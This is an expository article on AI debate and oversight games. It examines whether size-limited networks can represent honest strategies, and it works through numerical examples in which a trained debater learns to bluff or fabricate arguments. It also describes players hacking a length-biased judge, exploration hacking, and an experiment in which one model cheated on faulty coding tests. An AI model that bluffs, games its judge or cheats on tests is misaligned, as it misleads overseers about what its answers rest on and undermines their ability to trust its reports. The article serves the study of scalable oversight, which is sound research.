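# Whether limited-capacity networks can represent honest strategies in oversight games

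## Oversight games, honest strategies and policy classes

An oversight game is a training game in which AI players argue, or offer proofs, before a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller model. The judge's verdict sets their reward. Researchers design these games so that truthful play earns the most reward. Training the players to maximize reward should then push them towards the truth, even on questions the judge could not settle alone. The best-known example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The mathematical results about debate concern which play is best, but a particular neural network may be unable to play that way, because a network of a given size can compute only some functions.

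### Why a weak judge needs help

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can demonstrate them and the network can imitate the person. Others are too hard for the person to demonstrate but still easy to grade. For example, most people couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can see whether it landed. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks harder than either, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may not exist, so someone has to check that objection, then any objection to it, and so on. Debate continues this process until it reaches something the judge can check.

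Without such help, training against a weak judge can go wrong quickly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. When the solver faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell, because it was learning which wrong answers the judge accepts, a form of reward hacking. When an opposing player criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability the more useful result. A larger solver does not obviously make judging easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues had earlier found that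 larger models produce outputs that are harder to critique, though they also become better critics.

### The debate game

Two players, conventionally Alice and Bob, see a question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of considerations about beaches and weather. The argument ends when neither player can say anything more that would change the verdict. If the players are strong,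 Alice's failure to find a better reply is evidence that there isn't one.

That inference leans heavily on "strong". If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, Alaska wins and the judge is none the wiser.

Later protocols give the players different roles. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Alice solves the problem and Bob acts only as a critic, a player rewarded for showing that another player's answer is wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob assigns a probability to each. This design is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. All of these protocols depend on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether it holds in a given setting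 as an empirical question.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal version, a verifier gives Alice a payoff between −1 and 1 and gives Bob the negative of it. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and give Alice the share *r* of votes in her favour, while Bob gets 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. These payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing which play is best.

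The players compete because a shared bonus for honesty could lead them to collude. Irving and colleagues considered giving both players a bonus when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance in a form the judge could apply, so the players could earn the bonus by agreeing on a consistent lie.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against a given opponent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose each player in the vacation debate makes only one statement, and the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her best opening is to name the best destination truthfully.

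Irving and colleagues hope that this carries over to long debates on hard questions, so that in all equilibria both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly define a protocol as successful if *every* equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. One honest equilibrium among several would not be enough, since training might reach any of them.

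The original theoretical support for debate is a theorem about idealised players. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Under these assumptions, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge working alone could decide only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time.

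### From strategies to policies

In a single debate, a strategy is a plan for what to say about one question, given what the opponent has said so far. A neural network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every question rather than a separate plan for each. Each setting of the weights defines a policy, which is a rule that maps any question and transcript to the next message. The policy class of a network with a given architecture and size is the set of all policies it can express across all possible weight settings.

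Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, are explicit about which of these they mean. Their paper, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. It says in a footnote that the equilibrium in question is one over model weights or policies, and that the players reach it when neither can improve its expected payoff with a different policy. The expectation runs over all the questions that might come up. In the notation of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a question *x* comes from a distribution *μ*, and Alice's policy *A* against Bob's policy *B* earns *V*<sup>A,B</sup>(*x*) on it. Write *U*(*A*, *B*) for the average of this payoff over *x*. Then *A* is a best response to *B* when

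*U*(*A*, *B*) ≥ *U*(*A′*, *B*) for every *A′* in Alice's set of policies.

The effect of averaging payoff over questions depends on which policies the set contains. If it contains every function from questions and transcripts to messages, averaging is harmless, because the best policy can play the best strategy on each question separately. If the set is a policy class, the same weights determine how the network plays on every question, so a change that teaches it the passport argument may worsen its handling of a proof about prime numbers. For each question, some setting of the weights may play honestly, even though no single setting plays honestly on every question. The best policy in the class is then a compromise that does worse on some questions to achieve the highest average payoff.

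Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the strategy sets in their definition could be language models "of given architecture and size", which would make each set a policy class. They assume, but do not prove, that such a class contains the honest strategy, meaning the truthful play that a protocol prescribes and that its correctness proof shows to be best. The half of their theorem that guarantees a win for an honest Alice assumes that a *single* policy in her set answers the original question and every subquestion correctly, with high probability over the questions. This assumption is reasonable in a theorem about protocols, but someone about to train a particular network would need to check whether it holds.

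Irving and colleagues mention the same difficulty in a footnote to their 2018 paper, noting that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information. In chess, the whole board is visible, but a network that ends up in the same internal state for two different positions has to respond to both in the same way, as if it could not see the difference.

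The capacity that limits a policy class can mean the network's number of parameters (weights), its depth (number of layers), or the length of written reasoning it may produce before it answers. These are not interchangeable. For example, Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues restricted its debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which narrows what the policy can do without removing any weights.

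Current practice adds a further restriction by having both players share weights. Irving and colleagues suggested this to keep the players matched in strength, and Kenton and colleagues do it by giving one model different prompts to play Alice and Bob. One setting of the weights then determines both policies, so they cannot vary independently, and improving the solver might make the critic worse.

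Most theoretical work models limited players using computational complexity, which describes how the resources a computation needs grow with the length of its input. A fixed number of weights is a different kind of limit. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists as an open question whether other ways of formalising bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria in debate.

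### Two meanings of honesty

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. This makes honesty measurable wherever someone knows the correct answer and lets them state their goal as an upper bound on an error rate.

Elsewhere in the field, honesty usually concerns whether a system's statements match what it takes to be true. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog counts a statement as a lie when the model that generates it believes it is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores a model's honesty by whether its statement matches its own belief, as elicited by a separate prompt, and its accuracy by whether that belief matches the facts. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not reliably more honest. It can be awkward to describe a neural network as having beliefs, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)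 treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what the model assesses to be true. A definition that fits policies better is that a player is honest if it says what its own computation supports and nothing more.

Suppose the question is whether 391 is prime. Alice's network divides by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and finds no factor. It has no capacity left to try 17 or 19, so it effectively guesses at random, and Alice states without qualification that 391 is composite. The answer is correct, because 391 is 17 × 23, and it is honest by Buhl and colleagues' definition. But nothing in Alice's computation supported it, so she was dishonest in the second sense. If she had reported that 391 has no factor up to 13 and that she could not settle the rest, she would have been honest in the second sense without giving the correct answer.

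Whether debate would catch the lucky guess depends on what the judge evaluates. In the protocol of Kenton and colleagues, the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, not whether her reasoning is, so an accurate judge would reward the guess. A protocol that required Alice to name a factor would reveal that she had guessed. An error bound of the kind that Buhl and colleagues want limits how often a policy can guess, but only loosely. A coin toss on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so a policy with a 5% error rate could be guessing on up to a tenth of the questions.

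The difference between the two meanings matters most for small networks. A network too small to factor large numbers can get the factors right only by luck, but it might still be able to report how far it got. To allow for this, Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward a player who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Buhl and colleagues suggest a debate protocol that aims for honesty instead of correctness as future work. Existing proofs rely mostly on correctness, at least for Alice, the honest player, who has to get the subclaims right.

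### A missing strategy, a failed search and a mistaken judge

In discussing their theorem, Irving and colleagues say that, at least in theory, the only limits on debate are "the capacity of the ML models and our ability to train them". The judge's supervisory signal is not supposed to be a limit. In practice, the models' capacity, the training or the judge can fail, and a dishonest answer looks much the same whichever is the cause.

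Suppose Bob loses the vacation debate because he never mentions expedited passports. There may be no setting of his weights that would produce that argument where it is needed while keeping his play good elsewhere. In that case the strategy is missing, and further training of the same network can't supply it. If such a setting exists but training didn't find it, the search failed, and a better training run might succeed. Bob could also make the argument well and still lose because the judge is biased toward Alaska's glaciers. The fault is then the judge's, and more capacity and training will only teach Bob to appeal to that bias.

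Buhl and colleagues have a place for each of these in their safety case. They break the claim that training taught the system to play well into three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence they propose | Failure that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient pair of models exists that achieves an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | Missing strategy |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look reasonable | Failed search |
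| That local equilibrium is approximately the global one | Partial, with several gaps | Failed search, or a missing strategy |

The proof that would support existence defines "efficient" relative to Alice, in that Bob should need at most a polynomial factor more compute than she does. Such a proof would not establish whether the pair fits inside the network that a developer is about to train, which has a fixed number of weights and layers.

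On the step from local to global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that related small games, whose strategies fit in a table, can be solved in polynomial time, but that debate is not such a game. Gradient descent, the standard training method, could get stuck in a local minimum. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them, though they say ranking it above the other dangers is "mostly a hunch". These are problems of search, but the step can also fail because the network cannot represent the honest strategy. Even with perfect training, such a network may converge to the best pair of policies in its class, with a flat reward curve. That pair can still be far from the equilibrium of the full game, and better exploration would not help because the honest strategy is not in the class.

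Judge errors bear on a different branch of the safety case, the claim that the game rewards correctness. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones. The small experiment in the 2018 paper shows systematic errors almost in isolation. Irving and colleagues had two players argue over which digit a handwritten image showed, before a judge that saw only six pixels chosen by the players. The players were not trained networks but a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge was 59.4% accurate when shown randomly chosen pixels. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. They suspect this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not show that part of an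 8 was absent. Apart from noise in the search, the honest player's losses therefore came from the judge and the rules of the game, not from a policy class or a training run.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with trained language models. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit on critiques, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards lengthy text. They conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. Imposing limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but a critic with a subtle, correct objection may need more room. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

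Even with a sound judge, Irving and colleagues left open how approximately optimal players would behave, which matters because no practical system will play optimally. They hoped that near an equilibrium both players would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not setting out to mislead, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They treated whether training can find such play as a separate question. If a network's policy class lacks the honest strategy, even perfect training can give it only a substitute, which might earn almost as much reward as honest play but be much less truthful.

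## How a missing honest strategy can produce systematic dishonesty

A network that cannot play honestly may learn a substitute that is dishonest on a large and predictable share of questions. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The policy class lacks the honest strategy.
2. The class contains a misleading policy that, unless a critic exposes it, earns more than the best truthful policy in the class.
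3. The available critic doesn't expose the misleading policy often enough to cancel that advantage.
4. Training selects policies for their payoff.

If all four conditions hold, training produces the misleading policy even when it works perfectly, and the dishonesty is concentrated on the questions where the network cannot represent an honest strategy.

This four-part version is a reconstruction, as are the numerical example and the simple bound below, but published work contains most of the pieces. The closest source is an essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which compares what a lie gains with the chance that the opponent refutes it. In the essay's version of debate, a player earns 1 point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge, loses 2 points if the opponent then convincingly rebuts it, and gets 0 for conceding. If a lie convinces the judge at first and the opponent refutes it with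 probability *q*, it earns 1 − 2*q* points on average, which beats conceding whenever *q* is below a half. The essay tentatively concludes that a fairly reliable judge gives truth the advantage, but adds that if lies are hard to refute, opponents mostly won't try, and lying becomes safe. It considers how hard lies are to tell and to refute, but not network size.

In ordinary curve fitting, leaving the correct function out of the available class does limited harm. Suppose the truth is the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1, and the class contains only straight lines. Least-squares regression picks the line with the smallest average squared distance from the curve, which is *y* = *x* − 1/6. This line is wrong almost everywhere but never by more than 1/6, because regression selects for closeness to the truth. Training in an oversight game selects for payoff instead, and two policies with nearly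 the same payoff can differ enormously in how truthful they are.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of questions are easy, and the network answers them honestly and earns 1 on each. The honest strategy would also earn 1 on the hard 30%, but no policy in the class can carry it out there. On a hard question the network has these options:

- It can abstain, for which the judge pays 0.2.
- It can guess and admit that it is guessing, for which the judge gives half marks, 0.5.
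- It can bluff, by presenting the guess as a firm conclusion with an invented argument behind it. A bluff earns 1 unless the critic catches it, in which case it earns nothing. The critic catches 30% of bluffs, so a bluff earns 0.7 on average.

| Play on hard questions | Payoff on a hard question | Payoff over all questions | Share of answers that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy (not in the class) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
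| Abstain | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Guess and admit it | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Bluff | 0.7 | 0.91 | 30% |

Training for payoff selects the bluffing policy. The payoff shortfall is the honest strategy's payoff minus the highest payoff that any policy in the class earns against the same opponent and judge, here 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. A developer watching the reward would see a network within a tenth of the ideal, yet it bluffs on 30% of all questions, including every hard one, where the developer presumably most wanted help.

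If the critic catches a share *c* of bluffs, a bluff earns 1 − *c*, so admitted guessing becomes the better choice once the critic catches more than half. The developer can also keep the critic the same and increase the reward for abstaining, which becomes the best choice once it earns more than 0.7. The change is abrupt in both cases. For example, the network goes from bluffing on every hard question when the critic catches 49% of bluffs to never bluffing when it catches 51%. A real network would probably change more gradually, because bluffs are easier to catch on some questions than on others.

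The error rate would not show any of this. If the network's guess on a hard question is a coin toss between two answers, it gets 15% of all answers wrong whether it bluffs or admits that it is guessing. If honesty means correctness, as it does for Buhl and colleagues, the two policies are equally honest.

### How much dishonesty a shortfall allows

The honesty margin is the smallest amount of payoff that a single dishonest answer can lose compared with the honest strategy. In the example it is 0.3, because a bluff earns 0.7 on average where the honest strategy would earn 1. The margin and the shortfall together limit how often the best policy in the class can be dishonest.

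Let *L*(*x*) be the payoff that this policy loses on question *x* compared with the honest strategy. Assume that no answer beats the honest strategy, so *L*(*x*) is never negative, and that every dishonest answer loses at least the margin *m*. If the policy is dishonest on a share *δ* of questions, those questions alone contribute at least *δm* to its average loss, and no other question can bring the average down. The average loss is the shortfall *s*, by definition. So *δm* ≤ *s*, and therefore

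*δ* ≤ *s*/*m*.

In the example this gives 0.09/0.3 = 0.3, which is exactly the share of bluffs. If training stops at a policy that earns *α* less than the best in the class, the limit becomes (*s* + *α*)/*m*. The limit follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small.

The bound is reassuring only if the margin is large. Suppose the critic catches only 1% of bluffs. A network that bluffs on 30% of questions then earns 0.997 on average over all questions, a shortfall of only 0.003. The penalty for a dishonest answer depends on how good the critic and judge are, whereas least-squares regression always penalizes an error by its square, so a tiny average loss there leaves little room for large errors.

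The bound on dishonest answers also depends on the assumption that no answer beats the honest strategy. Judges can prefer longer answers, as Kenton and colleagues found. Suppose the judge gives short honest answers to easy questions only 0.9, and the network learns to earn 1 by padding them. The honest strategy then earns 0.93 in total, and a policy that pads and bluffs earns 0.91. The shortfall is only 0.02 because padding recovers most of the reward lost by bluffing. This would put the bound at 7%, but 30% of answers are still dishonest.

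Only some proofs about debate support this assumption. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that honest and correct play is best on each individual question in their protocol, at least when the judge's verdicts are right. The earlier prover-estimator protocol, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, guarantees honesty only on average over questions.

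Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit dishonesty in the prover-estimator protocol with a similar comparison of payoffs. They consider an approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits to a policy first and Bob then responds, and neither can do better by more than *α*. Suppose Alice answers a share *γ* of questions wrongly. Some policy of Bob's then holds her average payoff to at most (1 − *γ*)/*ρ*<sup>d+1</sup> + *η*. Here *d* is the depth of the debate, *ρ* is another parameter of the protocol, and *η* is a small allowance. Alice also has an honest policy that guarantees her at least (1 − 2*ε*)/*ρ*<sup>d+1</sup>, where *ε* is another small allowance. Combining these gives

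*γ* ≤ 2*ε* + *ρ*<sup>d+1</sup>(*η* + 2*α*).

The quantity 1/*ρ*<sup>d+1</sup> plays the part of the honesty margin, and it shrinks quickly with depth. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, for example, *ρ*<sup>d+1</sup> is 256, so an *α* of 0.001 is already enough to allow about half of Alice's answers to be wrong. (A thousandth sounds tiny, but honest play earns only about 0.004 in this case.)

The proof assumes that Alice's set of policies includes the honest one and that Bob's includes the one that punishes her. If the honest policy is missing and the best Alice can guarantee falls short by *s*, the same algebra adds *s* inside the brackets, though the published proof does not include this extension. The extension suggests that the guarantee weakens both when capacity is too small for honest play and when training stops too early, and that the same large factor multiplies both effects.

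### Whether the honest strategy is really missing

Every policy class includes some truthful policy, since even a very small network can abstain on everything and so never claim more than its computation supports. The first premise is only that the class lacks the honest strategy, which must also get answers right and defend them. The truthful policies that remain may earn low reward.

A network could also know an answer but be unable to defend it. Irving and colleagues worried that playing debate might take more capacity than knowing the answer. Buhl and colleagues suggest this could happen because some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and turning these into deductive arguments might require very large trees of subclaims. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where good taste in choosing experiments can be hard to justify step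 by step.

Suppose such a network correctly predicts that an experiment will fail. It can't reproduce the thousands of examples behind that prediction, so it makes up a simple three-step argument that isn't the real basis for its answer. As with the lucky guess about 391, a judge who checks only the final answer would reward the network. If the judge checks the argument, a network that reports relying on a hunch may receive a lower reward than one that makes up a plausible reason.

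### Paying for admitted ignorance

A more practical objection is that bluffing beats the truthful options only because the judge undervalues them. In the example, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.75 makes an abstaining policy worth 0.925 overall, compared with 0.91 for bluffing, so the network stops bluffing without any added capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this case for language models in general. They argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA, a set of hard science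 questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers, rather than adding new tests for hallucination.

Debate usually has a similar problem. When the judge only names a winner, a player who has run out of honest replies loses by conceding, so even a slim chance of getting away with a lie is worth taking. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight because only winning matters, not the final score. They note that lying could be a similar gamble. A network too small to find the honest argument would often be behind, and so would often have this incentive to lie.

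They suggest letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1, with Bob getting the negative of it, to penalize gambles that make the average result worse. The 2-point penalty in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* serves a similar purpose by making an honest concession better than a risky lie. Its author later acknowledged, after discussion with a commenter, that the essay offers little argument for preferring the penalty to zero-sum scoring.

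So the objection succeeds against a badly chosen payoff rule. But a good one is hard to choose because the judge can't tell which questions are too hard for the network. If abstaining always earns 0.75, a network that could answer a question honestly with a 70% chance of success will abstain. A reward for abstaining that is high enough to stop every bluff could leave the developer with a system that rarely answers difficult questions.

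To avoid this, Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding claims of ignorance only when they are justified. In their example, Alice and Bob debate who wins a board game, with a limit of 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will go on too long to settle, and the two then play it out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

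But holding out for 100 moves takes skill, and a network that can't find the winning line may not be able to justify its claim not to know either. Alice also has to show that the question is too hard for the debate, when it may only be too hard for her network. In that case, a stronger Bob would beat her by settling the question, even though her admission of ignorance was honest. If Bob shares her weights, he may be unable to settle it, and her admission would stand.

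Irving and colleagues also point out that the overseer can measure only half of the problem. Abstaining so often that debate becomes useless is easy to notice. It is much harder to notice when Alice bluffs when she should admit ignorance, if Bob can't win by pointing this out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* still lists as an open problem whether a system can pass on low-confidence questions while the overseer keeps a guaranteed limit on the overall loss.

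### A critic that only has to check

The example assumes that the critic catches 30% of bluffs. A critic the same size as the player could catch some bluffs even on questions that neither can answer, because refuting an answer can be much easier than producing one. A network too small to factor 391 could still multiply two numbers. If Alice claims that 391 is 13 × 31, Bob can point out that the product is 403.

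Li and colleagues show that this advantage extends to some arguments made of many fuzzy parts. In their example, Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers on it are sound and support it. The assumption is justified if a majority do. If she is lying about the conclusion, fewer than half support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from those she cited in support, and his chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. He doesn't need to know the literature or which papers she misdescribed. When the debate reaches its final depth, the judge examines the selected claim directly.

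With the earlier payoffs, one such check would reduce the value of a bluff to 0.75, which is still more than the 0.5 for an admitted guess. Three independent checks raise the chance of catching a lie to about 58%, making a bluff worth less than an admitted guess. A very limited critic could do this, since picking papers at random takes almost no capacity.

Alice could try to avoid the check by making a more fragile argument. If she claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol of Li and colleagues therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. This addresses much of the danger of obfuscated arguments, but it also means that Alice can't win honestly on questions for which every good argument is fragile.

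Depth is the more serious limit. Each paper's soundness may need an argument, and each part of that argument may need another. If a lie survives at every level and Bob has a one-in-four chance of following it each time, he follows it through three levels in only one in 64 debates on average. The players would need 45 independent runs to raise his chance above half. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use the judge's verdicts but has no information about how the judge reaches them. A small critic can therefore defeat the bluffing policy when arguments are shallow and robust, or when the developer can run many repetitions. With long arguments and a single debate per question, the chance of catching a bluff could easily fall below 30%.

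### Whether training finds the bluff

The last premise treats training as a search for the highest payoff. But developers start from a model that already has habits from earlier training, and those habits may keep it from ever trying a bluff that would raise its payoff. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers some evidence that models differ in these habits. In one experiment, AI agents worked on coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas.

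The Claude results count against the idea that a model must cheat whenever honesty can't earn full marks. They are weaker evidence about what training does, because the experiment tested models that were already trained and didn't reward them for passing the faulty tests. The experiment is also only an analogy for limited capacity, because the task itself offered no honest way to earn full marks, and a network of any size would have faced the same choice.

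As AISI notes, safety properties proved for an equilibrium hold only if training converges well enough. Someone who thinks that training won't find the highest-reward policy when the class lacks an honest strategy can't then rely on it to find the honest strategy when the class contains one. If a model's habits favour honesty in both cases, the safety comes from those habits rather than from the game.

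### Mistakes and bluffs

A small network will get hard questions wrong whatever its incentives, and those errors may not be dishonest. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods first arise from statistical error, because a model can't always distinguish false statements from facts, and then persist because of how evaluators grade answers. A larger or better-trained network would make fewer statistical errors, and better grading would help with the rest.

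A regular pattern in the errors isn't enough to distinguish deception from limited capacity. For example, a straight line fitted to *y* = *x*² is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and no deception is involved. A better test is to change the critic, retrain the network and see whether the errors change too.

Suppose the critic in the example improves until it catches 60% of bluffs. A bluff is then worth 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for an admitted guess. If the network can recognise hard questions, training replaces its bluffs with admitted guesses. The bluffs depended on a weak critic, which is good reason to call them dishonest even if nothing in the network resembles an intention to deceive.

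Now suppose the network can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones and must treat them all alike. Abstaining on everything earns 0.2, and labelling every answer a guess earns 0.5. Answering everything with confidence earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, so training keeps the confident policy despite the better critic. On 30% of questions, the network still presents its answer as having support that it lacks, but it seems more natural to call this a mistake, since the network can't single out the answers that need a warning. It needs more capacity, or at least a way to detect its own limits.

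Another way to separate them is to look inside the network. Irving and colleagues proposed giving each player access to the other's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They argue that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It might work on the network that recognises hard questions, because its activations must distinguish them, but it would not help with the other network, which has no such signal.

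For a safety case, the distinction may matter less than how the errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every wrong answer has the worst possible consequences, whatever its cause. They then argue that the system is unlikely to make enough bad moves within one research project to sabotage it. That likelihood depends on how errors are spread across projects as well as on their average rate. Suppose a project involves ten answers and eight bluffs would ruin it. If the system bluffs independently on 30% of answers, the chance of eight or more bluffs is about 0.2%. If instead 30% of projects contain only hard questions, on which it always bluffs, and the rest contain only easy ones, on which it never does, the average rate is the same but the chance of ruin is 30%.

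## Equilibria when each player has a restricted set of policies

The worked example held the critic fixed at catching 30% of bluffs, but a real critic trains alongside the player it criticises. If Alice bluffs more, Bob gains more from learning to catch bluffs, and once he catches most of them, Alice does better with some other policy. How dishonest she ends up depends on which pair of policies they settle on, and each player can settle only on a policy that its network can express.

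A restricted equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching to another policy in its own class. As before, write *U*(*A*, *B*) for Alice's average payoff, with Bob getting whatever Alice doesn't. Then *A*₀ and *B*₀ form a restricted equilibrium when

*U*(*A*, *B*₀) ≤ *U*(*A*₀, *B*₀) ≤ *U*(*A*₀, *B*)

for every *A* in Alice's class and every *B* in Bob's.

This definition compares Bob's policy only with others in his class, so a pair of policies can satisfy it even if a policy outside that class would easily beat Alice's. Exploitability measures how vulnerable her policy is to such opponents. If both players could use any policy, Alice could guarantee herself a certain average payoff, called the value of the game. The exploitability of her policy is this value minus what the policy earns on average against the most damaging opponent, who may use any policy.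 *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009), a study of poker programs, calls exploitability the natural metric when nobody knows how the opponent will play.

### A debate with three moves on each side

Suppose Alice can give the right answer with an argument the judge can check (supported truth), the right answer with no argument (bare truth), or a wrong answer with an invented argument (fabrication). Bob can accept what she says, try to refute it by pointing to a specific error, or make a generic attack, such as complaining that she hasn't considered every alternative. The invented numbers below give Alice's chance of winning.

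| | Accept | Refute | Generic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported truth | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bare truth | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fabrication | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

When every move is available, supported truth is Alice's best choice against every move Bob can make, so she plays it. Bob's best reply is the generic attack, and Alice then wins 80% of the time, so the value of the full game is 0.8.

Now suppose Alice's network can't produce the supporting argument. If she always states the bare truth, Bob makes generic attacks and she wins 30% of the time. She never wins if she always fabricates, because Bob refutes her. She does better by mixing the two. If she fabricates with probability *p*, she wins with probability 0.6(1 − *p*) against Refute and 0.3 + 0.3*p* against the generic attack. The first probability falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so her guaranteed chance of winning is highest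 where they are equal, at *p* = 1/3. She then wins 40% of the time whichever attack Bob chooses. Bob refutes one time in three and otherwise attacks generically, so Alice's two moves are equally likely to win.

If Bob's network also can't find specific errors, he can't play Refute. Against the generic attack, a fabrication wins 60% of the time and a bare truth wins 30%, so Alice always fabricates.

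| Missing moves | Alice's play | Alice's chance of winning | Exploitability of her policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supported truth | 0.8 | 0 |
| Refute | Supported truth | 0.8 | 0 |
| Supported truth | Fabricates one time in three | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Supported truth and Refute | Always fabricates | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Losing Refute does no harm as long as Alice can support the truth. A developer who tested a weak critic against a strong debater would see only honest play, and might then be surprised when the same critic let fabrications through from a smaller debater. Testing Bob alone by measuring his exploitability wouldn't reveal the problem either. Without Refute he always makes the generic attack, as he would in the full game, so even the best possible Alice can't beat him more than 80% of the time. His exploitability is therefore zero even when Alice fabricates every answer.

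The reward is also misleading. When Alice is already missing an argument and Bob loses Refute too, her win rate rises from 40% to 60%, but her exploitability doubles.

Exploitability is a better signal than reward here, but it doesn't measure honesty. Alice could always tell the bare truth, but that policy wins only 30% of the time at worst, so its exploitability is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the policy that fabricates a third of the time. The least exploitable policy left to her therefore involves lying. This is partly because the judge, after a generic attack, rejects 70% of bare truths but only 40% of fabrications. If the judge instead accepted 60% of bare truths after such an attack, Alice's safest policy would be never to fabricate.

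The earlier bound on dishonesty, the payoff shortfall divided by the honesty margin, applies to one fixed opponent at a time. It does not determine which opponent will result from training.

### When no equilibrium exists

The one-in-three mixture requires Alice's network to randomise in the right proportion. Suppose instead that each player's class contains only policies that make the same move every time, and that Alice's class does not include supported truth. If Alice tells the bare truth, Bob attacks generically. Alice then switches to fabrication, and Bob switches to Refute. Alice then returns to the bare truth and the cycle repeats, so no pair of policies is stable.

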